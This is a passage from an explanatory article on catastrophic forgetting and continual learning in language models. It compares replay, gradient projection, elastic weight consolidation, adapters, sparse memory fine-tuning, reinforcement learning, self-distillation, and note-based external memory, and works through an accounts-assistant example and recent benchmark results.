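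When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift by calculation in a small transformer, the sudden collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. Its recall of old facts collapsed and partly recovered when they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned facts, but never recovered when they trained it on real products and their makers. The kind of product hints at the kind of maker, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Subtracting one main direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts in both cases. This is strong evidence that the facts were still stored, but it comes from one pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues expect recovery to be weaker on real data.

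Some of the damage is harder to undo. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), researchers froze different parts of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights to see where the forgetting happened. It was concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. Each output token has its own row of weights, which the model uses to score how likely that token is to come next. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others, so it can only lower the score of a token that never appears. If the assistant trains for months on invoices in English, its German may get worse this way. In the study, correcting the altered rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

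That result fits poorly with the work on hidden facts. In the simplified network that Palit and colleagues analysed, the output weights for old answers barely changed, and most of the early forgetting was reversible. The experiments used different training data, and forgetting may have more than one cause. Until a developer tries brief retraining or a different prompt, a drop in test scores could therefore mean either that the model has lost a skill or that the skill is still there but hidden.

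### When the room does run out

A network with only two weights can't fit every set of tasks. Suppose the earlier example also had a task C, with input (0, 1) and target 0. B requires w₁ to be 0, C requires w₂ to be 0, and A requires them to add up to 1. No pair of weights satisfies all three, so the network will get at least one task wrong whatever the order of training.

Language models can reach the same point. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer stores 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can store at most about 3 megabytes. They trained one such model on 20 tokens of mostly English text per weight and another on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish while penalising changes to their existing predictions. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one was nearly full and could improve its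 Spanish only by losing some of its English.

This matters for deployed systems because developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. Such a model may be good value at release but a poor choice for a customer who wants to keep training it. Even so, in these experiments the training method affected forgetting more than model size did.

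### Networks that stop learning

A network can also get worse at learning new tasks after it has learned many others, even when it doesn't have to remember the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of object using 600 pictures of each, and the researchers then tested it on new pictures of the same two kinds.

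The networks got almost 90% of the test pictures right on early tasks, but around 77% by the 2,000th task, about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The tasks were not getting harder, because the researchers chose the pairs at random. Forgetting can't explain the drop either, because each test covered only the pair the network had just studied.

In another experiment, researchers taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time and keeping all the earlier pictures in the training data. It ended up about five percentage points less accurate than a network of the same design trained from scratch on all 100. Both networks had the same number of weights and the same pictures, so the gap came from the state in which earlier training had left the weights. The researchers saw similar declines when a simulated four-legged robot used reinforcement learning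 to keep adapting its walk as the friction of the ground changed.

Part of the explanation is that some units in a network stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training makes this sum negative for every input, the slope of the loss for the unit's weights is zero, so gradient descent can't change them. Dohare and colleagues found that these dead units accumulated during training. The weights also grew larger and the remaining units became less varied, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on. A new network starts with small, random, varied weights. Resetting a few little-used units to such values kept the older networks learning.

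These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, and few deployed models go through thousands of separate rounds of training. An accounts assistant that trained every night would take about five and a half years to reach 2,000 rounds, and most vendors would have replaced the model long before then. One night's invoices are also much more like the next night's than one random pair of objects is like another.

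## Which training methods reduce forgetting?

A developer can protect old skills while a model learns new ones by adding old examples to the training data, restricting how the weights move, changing only a few weights, or training on text the model might have produced anyway. The two-weight network from the last section is small enough that we can calculate the effects of replay, gradient projection and elastic weight consolidation exactly. Training on task A leaves its weights at (0.5, 0.5), and ordinary training on task B then moves them to (0, 0.5), although (0, 1) would solve both tasks.

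### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into training on new ones. In the two-weight network, the developer keeps A's one example and trains on the sum of the two losses:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$$

At (0.5, 0.5) the error on A is zero, so the first step depends only on B. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers w₁ to 0.45. A's output is now 0.95, which is too low, so the next step raises w₂ to 0.505 and lowers w₁ to 0.41. Training ends at (0, 1), the only point where both errors are zero.

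A language model may need little old data to limit forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) cites a fine-tuning experiment in which replaying a 1% share of old examples prevented much of the forgetting. The timing of replay also matters. Most replay schedules count training steps, but some steps change the weights far more than others. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead schedules replay by how far training has moved the weights, spacing the sessions along a curve modelled on human forgetting. The paper reports less forgetting in models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights.

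The main objection to replay is that someone has to keep the old data. Chen and colleagues point to unresolved privacy problems, and an accounting vendor may have no right to keep a former customer's invoices. A company that fine-tunes a model made by someone else usually doesn't have the original training data. The amount of stored data also grows with every task. Replay also does not prevent loss of plasticity, which the University of Alberta researchers saw even in a network whose training data still included all the earlier pictures.

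### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the update instead of the data. Before each step, the software removes the part of the update that would alter A's output. At (0.5, 0.5), the slope of B's loss is g = (0.5, 0), and A's input is x_A = (1, 1). The corrected slope is

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot x_A}{x_A \cdot x_A}\,x_A = (0.5,\,0) - \tfrac{0.5}{2}(1,\,1) = (0.25,\,-0.25)$$

Each step now lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount. Their sum stays at 1, so A's output stays at 1, and training stops at (0, 1). Hou and colleagues list Gradient Episodic Memory and Orthogonal Gradient Descent as examples of this approach.

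Protecting directions also limits how much a network can learn. In the example, once the network has learned A and B, the software has to protect the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every movement of two weights is some combination of those, so the network can't learn anything else. A larger network has many more directions, but each protected output uses one up. In a network with hidden layers, the directions that don't change A's output also shift as the weights move, so the protection is exact only for very small steps. Storing the directions also takes a lot of memory. Each one has as many numbers as the network has weights, so a single direction for an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

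### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a cheaper form of protection. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the new task's loss for moving weights that mattered to the old one:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here w*_i is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i measures how important weight i is to A. Near the end of training on A, it equals the second derivative of A's loss with respect to that weight, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weight moves in either direction. F_i is an entry of the Fisher information matrix, and the software can estimate it from first derivatives, which makes it practical for large networks. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for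 the important ones.

In the two-weight network F is 1 for both weights. With λ = 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

This is lowest at (0.25, 0.5). A's output is 0.75 instead of 1 and B's is 0.25 instead of 0, so the network solves neither task. But the total squared error is half what it is after ordinary training on B. Changing λ doesn't help, because a larger λ reduces the error on A but increases it on B, and no value of λ moves w₂ away from 0.5.

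The penalty treats each weight separately, but A depends on the sum of w₁ and w₂, so lowering w₁ does A no harm if w₂ rises by the same amount. The mixed second derivative of A's loss, which is also 1, captures this dependence, but the method leaves it out. Including it would make the penalty ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is A's own loss, and training would reach (0, 1), as it does with replay. But the full table of second derivatives has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for 8 billion weights.

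Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed random way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. Weighting the penalty by F let the network learn a long series of tasks with only a modest growth in errors. In a harder test, one network learned ten Atari video games in turn. With ordinary training, it never played more than one of them well at a time. With the penalty, it learned several, though it didn't match ten separate networks. The system for this test also had short-term replay, a module that recognised the current game, and a few weights reserved for each game, so the improvement wasn't due to the penalty alone.

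The researchers also added noise to a game-playing network only in directions that were irrelevant according to F. The score fell, so F did not capture some weights that mattered. In a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found much less forgetting on handwritten digits and slightly worse learning of new tasks.

### Separate modules and adapters

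If a developer gives each task its own weights and freezes the rest, training on a new task can't damage the old task's weights. Progressive networks add new modules as tasks arrive. PackNet prunes an existing network to free weights, then reserves them for the next task. The drawbacks are that tasks share less of what they learn and that something has to choose the right module when the system is in use. For example, the accounts assistant gets no benefit from its intact payroll adapter if it processes a payroll query with its payables adapter.

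Adapters protect the original weights in the same way. But while an adapter is attached, its added matrices change the output on every input, including inputs unrelated to the new task.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues measured this trade-off in Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained the model on 20 billion tokens of Python code, then tested it on programming problems and, to see what it had forgotten, on common-sense and school science questions. Full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on the programming problems, compared with 22.4% for the best adapter, which had a rank of 256. On the common-sense and science questions, the adapter scored 61.7% and full fine-tuning scored 54.5%.

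An adapter might forget less only because it has learned less, and some of these results fit that explanation. In mathematics, full fine-tuning on raw text learned much more than adapters and forgot about the same amount. But when Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions paired with answers, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and still forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) likewise found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new task equally well, except in a smaller language model, where adapters trained at high learning rates forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss of old abilities with ordinary adapters. Adding an importance penalty like Kirkpatrick's recovered about four percentage points, but a stronger penalty slowed or reduced learning.

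Adapters give even less protection when a developer keeps training the same one. The original weights are safe, but new training can overwrite what the adapter learned earlier. In *SLoRA*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on two tasks in a row and found that removing the less important parts of the second update improved performance on the first task. Their method for filtering out those parts reduced forgetting by 29%. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem, but the developer then has to maintain a growing collection.

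### Updating a few memory slots

A new fact may need only a tiny part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its ordinary layers with a memory layer. This layer has a million slots, each holding a key and a value, both lists of trained numbers. For each token, the layer does four lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and combines their values.

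Training all the slots that a new fact touches still causes heavy forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch of training text uses slot i, |B| is the number of background batches drawn from general text (1,000 in the experiments), and b(i) is the number of those background batches that use slot i. A slot that accounts for 5% of the current lookups but appears in every background batch scores zero, while one that accounts for 1% and appears in nine background batches scores about 0.046. Training changes only the values of the top-scoring slots, 500 of them when the model learns single facts.

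The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. For the same amount of new knowledge, its score on those questions dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Each method used the optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) that suited it best. Sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three used the same optimiser, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the whole gap.

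These striking results come from a small model learning facts, which a developer could simply store as text. Lin and colleagues say they want to extend the method to skills such as coding, where looking things up helps less. Their model was built with a memory layer from the start, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pre-training. It also reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning on the same facts severely damaged the models' ability to solve school mathematics problems.

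### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on example answers, though it was not designed to. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used one method or the other to train dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, each attempt was scored only as a success or a failure. As those models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed. The fine-tuned models also improved at the new task but got worse at old ones, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

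Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training shifts the model's output probabilities. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on outputs it has just produced. It makes successful outputs more likely, but these were already fairly likely. Example answers written by someone else may be ones the model would almost never have given.

Suppose the accounts department accepts either "marketing" or "promotions" as the code for courier invoices. Before training, the assistant answers "freight" with probability 0.5, "marketing" with 0.4 and "promotions" with 0.1. Rewarding either correct answer equally removes "freight" and leaves the other two in their old proportion, at 0.8 and 0.2. A clerk's example answers that always say "promotions" push its probability towards 1. The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

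$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training. The shift is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, although the assistant is always right in both. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score settles on the correct solution with the smallest shift.

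To test whether the shift predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to label pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any odd label for an odd digit. The size of the shift on the digits, measured as above, accounted for 93% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Swapping the two distributions in the measure, to give D(π₀‖π), raised this to 96%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%, even after scaling each change by that weight's importance, as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, the shift in outputs accounted for 71% of the variation, and the researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

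Two further experiments suggest that nothing else about reinforcement learning protects old skills. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the digit network on labels chosen to shift it as little as possible, and it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the second, a version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct answers protected old skills just as well as the usual kind. This counts against a proposal by others that the protection comes from also training on wrong answers to make them less likely. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

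The link between shift and forgetting can't hold for every network, as the two-weight example shows. The weights (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) give the same output on B, so the shift on the new task is identical, but only (0, 1) preserves A. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift causes more forgetting and haven't tested the largest models. Staying close to the original outputs can also make a new task harder to learn. If the assistant almost never proposes "marketing" for a courier invoice, it will rarely produce a correct attempt to learn from.

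### Self-distillation

Many jobs come with good examples but no automatic score. A senior bookkeeper can show how to handle a disputed invoice, but can't easily write a program that grades every attempt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) showed how to do on-policy training from examples alone. Distillation usually trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Here the teacher and student are copies of the same model, but only the teacher has a worked example in its context window. The student writes an answer, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each token of that answer towards the teacher's.

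The method relies on the teacher answering in its own words instead of copying the example. In a test of tool use, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with one. Its outputs with the example differed from its ordinary outputs about half as much as a fine-tuned model's did (0.68 against 1.26 on the KL measure). If *RL's Razor* is right about the cause of forgetting, this smaller difference is why the method causes less forgetting.

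The researchers then trained the Qwen model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill fell once training moved on to the next. A separate experiment used medical data containing only final answers to train a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and preserved most of the reasoning length.

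Self-distillation works better in larger models, because the model has to make good use of the example in its context window. On the science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight model, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. Some forgetting remains at any size. The student also sometimes copies phrases that make no sense without the example, such as "Based on the text". The method is also poorly suited to large changes in how a model responds, such as teaching it to reason step by step. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher copy gets feedback, such as error messages, instead of a correct answer. For the accounts assistant, that could be a notice that the month's reconciliation doesn't balance.

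### Continual pre-training

A developer that wants to add a year of new text to a model faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Repeating pre-training on all the old and new data gets more expensive with every update. If each year's new text were as large as the original training set, the fourth update would require training on five sets instead of one.

Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during pre-training, so the last steps are very small. If training continues from the existing model with such small steps, the model adapts poorly to new text, but raising the rate again makes it forget more. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate, gradually lowered it again, and used replay to limit the forgetting. They devoted 5% of training to old data for a new collection of English text, and 25% for German text, which differed much more from the mostly English original.

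A model with 405 million weights trained this way matched one trained from scratch on all the data, in both loss and average score on standard tests, for both English and German. A 10-billion-weight model did the same on English. The replayed text replaced some of the new text instead of lengthening the training, so the model saw less new material. Ibrahim and colleagues advise trying several proportions of replayed text in short runs, because the differences between them appear early.

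DeepSeek later used a similar approach on a much larger scale, training its DeepSeek-V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them from the original data. It started from a version saved before the learning rate had dropped, so it didn't have to raise the rate again. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the model got much better at programming and kept most of its ability in ordinary language. This is good evidence that replay works at the scale of commercial models, but it applies to updates of 100 billion tokens or more, far more than an accounts department could supply.

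### What the methods cost

In Chen and colleagues' qualitative ratings, replay needs the most storage, while separate modules are the least demanding to train but add a small delay each time the system is used. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | What the developer has to store | Extra work in training | What new learning may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples | Training on them again | New text displaced by old text |
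| Gradient projection | Old examples, or a direction for each protected output | Correcting every update | Anything that needs a protected direction |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Two extra numbers per weight | Measuring importance after each task | Tasks that need to change important weights |
| Separate adapters | One adapter per task | Little | Large amounts of material, and sharing between tasks |
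| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A memory layer and its background counts | Ranking the slots for each batch | Little for facts, untested for skills |
| Reinforcement learning | No old data | Scored attempts, often several per problem | Answers the model almost never gives |
| Self-distillation | No old data, but good examples of the new task | About 2.5 times the computing and 4 times the hours of ordinary fine-tuning | Large changes in how the model responds |

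Developers can combine these methods, which would make sense for the accounts assistant. The vendor has the original data, so it could use replay when it updates the underlying model. The department could store its own practices in an adapter trained by self-distillation on the clerks' corrections.

Some of the best evidence from 2026 on training in sequence comes from tasks that resemble office work. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-weight models on simulated household chores, then online shopping, then questions that required searching for information. Average accuracy across the three tasks rose from 39% to 73% in the Qwen model and from 30% to 75% in the Llama model. Both forgot only 1.47 points on average, by a measure almost identical to F,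 and their scores on general tests hardly changed.

Ordinary fine-tuning on four areas of mathematics gave much less consistent results. The Llama model forgot 4.39 points on average, but the Qwen model forgot 42.41, and its score on a separate test of school mathematics fell from 63% to under 8%. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should focus less on limiting change and more on connecting new material with procedures the model already has. They added a short general method to each training problem, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify the result". With this addition, the Qwen model forgot only 7.10 points and scored 39% on the school mathematics test. Yet it averaged 25.1% on the four areas it had trained on, slightly below its 26.3% before training, so the training produced no measurable net gain in those areas.

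The chores and the mathematics were different tasks, so comparing them can't show that reinforcement learning caused the better result, although *RL's Razor* would predict it. The models are also far smaller than today's leading ones. Self-distillation has worked in a model with 14 billion weights on a single task and in one with 7 billion on three tasks in a row. An accounts assistant updated every month would go through more rounds of training in half a year than either of these models did.

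## Can a system learn from its work without changing its weights?

The accounts department could let the assistant keep notes instead of training it. Such notes are a form of external memory, the term researchers use for text that a system stores and later reads back into its context window. The weights stay as the vendor released them, so a new note can't cause catastrophic forgetting, though a bad one can still mislead the assistant.

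Learning this way is a cycle. For example, an assistant codes an invoice from a van rental firm as "vehicle purchases", and a clerk changes the code to "equipment hire". The harness then prompts the model, which has the invoice and the correction in its context window, to write a lesson. The model writes "When a supplier rents us vehicles, use equipment hire", and the harness stores that sentence with a search phrase. When another rental invoice arrives weeks later in a new conversation, the model or the harness searches the store and retrieves the sentence, and the model acts on it.

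Every step can fail. If the clerk fixes the ledger without telling the assistant, the assistant gets no feedback. The model may write too broad a lesson, for example that this supplier's invoices are always for equipment hire, and then miscode the invoice when the department buys a used van from the same supplier. The search may miss the note because the new invoice says "lease" instead of "hire", or the model may read the note and fail to apply it.

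### Logs, lessons and skill libraries

The simplest external memory is a raw log of everything that happened, but it grows quickly, and the model has to work out the lesson again each time it reads the log. A summarised lesson is short and easy to search, but it contains only what seemed important when the model wrote it.

A skill library stores procedures the system can reuse directly, such as programs or step-by-step instructions. For language models, the idea goes back to Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023. Voyager used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program worked, Voyager saved it with a description, and later looked up programs whose descriptions fitted a new task. New programs could call old ones, so the library became more capable while GPT-4's weights stayed the same.

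Today's skills are usually folders containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples, as *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The researchers counted about two million publicly shared skills. They then tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by people who knew the field. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In finance and economics, it rose from 19.1% to 33.3%.

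In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested with skills the models wrote for themselves, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some models never opened the files they had written, some used up effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some wrote confidently wrong instructions. But these models wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no feedback to learn from. *Skill∞* (2026) reports much better results from a method that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On the same benchmark, its skills reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills and 45.5% for none.

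Finding the right skill gets harder as a library grows. Li and colleagues gave each task a small folder of relevant skills, and their systems usually opened it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested a more realistic choice by adding irrelevant skills or having the system search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even when the right skills were available.

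### An experiment with bank customers

The most direct test of the whole cycle is *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). It tests Spark, a memory system made by the researchers' employer, The Memory Company, so independent replication would be valuable. The test has 97 tasks in which an AI agent serves a bank customer, played by another language model with a hidden goal. The agent can search about 700 policy documents and change the bank's records. It succeeds only if the records end up exactly right.

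The agent was Mistral Large, with its weights frozen. It worked through all the tasks up to four times. Without memory, it started from nothing on each attempt. In the "experience" condition, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and then wrote a rule of the form "when the customer does this, do that". After a failure in the experience condition, it didn't know the right answer, so it could record only what to avoid. On later attempts, the agent had to decide for itself whether to search these notes.

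In a further test, Mistral Large could read, but not add to, a store that the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 had built under instruction.

| Memory available to Mistral Large | Success rate | 95% interval | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.031 to 0.108 | 13 |
| Its own experience | 0.103 | 0.057 to 0.157 | 16 |
| Instruction | 0.170 | 0.116 to 0.229 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's store | 0.289 | 0.222 to 0.358 | 51 |

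Tablan and colleagues calculated each interval by drawing 97 tasks at random from the original 97, allowing repeats, 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting success rates. The intervals for no memory and experience overlap, but both conditions used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is better. That comparison gives an improvement of 0.039 from experience, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.072, so experience probably helped, though perhaps only slightly. The improvement from instruction is 0.106, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.157. Each condition ran only once, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

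The last row of the table overstates the benefit of the borrowed store, because Claude's store was full from the first attempt while Mistral's own started empty. Under instruction, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Its fourth-attempt rate of 0.237 is a fairer comparison with the 0.289 it reached using Claude's store. Both models had received the correct actions after every failure, so the remaining gap may mean that Claude wrote clearer rules.

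The agent showed little sign of getting better at banking in general. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from nearly all the other tasks, but in that round Mistral solved 5 tasks with experience and 9 with instruction, against 6 with no memory. These differences are small enough to be chance. The lessons helped when the same situation came up again. Tablan and colleagues suspect that they didn't help more widely because the tasks have little in common. An accounts department may see more overlap between invoices.

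### Why instruction solved more but held less

Instruction led to more solved tasks than experience did because being told only that an action was wrong gives a model little information. A model that can't find the right action may collect warnings against several wrong ones without learning what to do instead. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 5 with experience and 22 with instruction.

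The model repeated its successes less reliably with instruction than with experience, though. The hold rate, which is the chance that a task solved on one attempt is solved again on the next, was 0.65 with instruction and 0.88 with experience. Tablan and colleagues don't test an explanation. One possibility is that experience preserves only solutions the model has already found and carried out by itself, while instruction also gives it solutions to tasks that are too hard for it to complete every time.

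Their task-by-task results partly support this. On the 15 tasks that Mistral solved at least once in both conditions, it repeated 21 of 24 successes with experience and 20 of 27 with instruction. On the 17 tasks it solved only with instruction, it repeated 8 of 16, so harder tasks explain some of the gap. Chance may explain much of the rest, since the interval for the difference in hold rates runs from 0.02 to 0.47.

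Even a system with no memory repeats some successes, because some tasks are consistently easy for it. Mistral repeated 61% of its successes without memory, so the 65% rate is weak evidence that it retained anything. The evidence is better for Claude Sonnet 5, which repeated 83% of its successes under instruction and 70% without memory, while its success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

### Improvement over a sequence of tasks

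Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a system gets better as it works through related tasks that aren't identical. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure the improvement by running each system twice, once with its memory and once starting fresh on every task:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here r is the average score and r_max is the highest possible score. A system that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with memory, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Subtracting the fresh score matters because a strong model can do well without learning anything.

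In one of the six areas Asawa and colleagues tested, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The researchers often saw systems hold on to early mistakes despite feedback. The accounts assistant would face the same problem if the department reorganised its ledger codes and left last year's notes in the store.

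Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the context window. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 7.8% with a notepad and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but GPT-5.4 gained slightly more, 20.2%, with Mem0, a product that extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones. The sequences were only tens of tasks long, which favours keeping the full history.

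The gains also depended on what the systems had to learn. Sonnet was better at remembering what it had seen than at working out a hidden pattern. Its gains were clearest in sales forecasting and in a radio-monitoring task, where it had to remember transmitters that had gone quiet. It gained very little in poker, or in disease studies where it had to separate real causes from coincidences.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. A system must pass each assignment to reach the next, which means meeting every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs.

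These scores reflect both learning and general ability. The exam's developers acknowledge that they would have to repeat the test with the memory wiped before each job to separate the two. The harness also affects the scores, since the same six models passed 28% of assignments on average in one harness and 17% in another. But harnesses differ in more than how they store lessons, so learning may not explain the whole gap.

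### Five hundred days of work in one window

If full history works so well, a large enough context window might make note-taking unnecessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that in-context learning may be enough for continual learning. Suppose a job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day, or roughly 22,000 English words. A window of 15 million tokens then holds

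$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000} = 500 \text{ days}$$

At 250 working days a year, that is two years, and most clerks know their job well before then.

Context windows on the market are much smaller. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached one million tokens by March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), which would last 33 days at the same rate. The rate is also an assumption. If the assistant processed 300 invoices a day at 1,000 tokens each, even 15 million tokens would last only 50 days.

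Models have become much better at finding things in long texts. In one common test, a model must find a particular one of eight very similar passages hidden in a long text. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-passage test at lengths between 512,000 and one million tokens. *MSA* (2026) describes an experimental model whose question-answering score, in its developers' own test, fell only 8.8% as its memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens.

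But learning a job from its records takes more than finding a passage. The assistant might need to work out which ledger codes are still valid after a year of changes, or notice which kinds of invoices the clerks tend to query. *LEAPS* (2026) tested how well 30 models could track changes and learn patterns in texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models did worse at both as the texts got longer, even those that looked equally good at recall. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on easy questions about texts of 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply as the questions got harder. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than Astra, so the newest models may do better. None of these experiments measured whether a model does a job better when given 500 days of records from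 that job.

Long windows also cost more to run, because the model takes longer to produce each token as the text grows. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the difference at up to seven times for leading open models. It argues for frequent compaction, which replaces the window's contents with a summary. Models that did this lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks. On long software projects, their performance did not collapse even when they took at most one action between summaries.

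Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment that seems to contradict this, in which compaction lost 60% of the stored facts. Both results could be right, because a model can finish one task with only the facts relevant to it. Over a longer period, the model may need a fact that looked useless when it wrote its summary, such as a clerk's passing remark in January that turns out to matter in December.

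### Can notes carry a skill?

Memory can be practical with a window much smaller than 15 million tokens. Suppose a model has a one-million-token window and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. Longer documents can stay on disk, with notes that point to them. By the time the space runs out, the vendor may have released a better model, which can read the old notes, shorten them and continue adding to them. The notes cover what is specific to one employer and the vendor's training provides general skill, so nobody has to train a model on one department's invoices. Developers could also train models to write better notes by scoring each set on how well a fresh copy of the model works with it.

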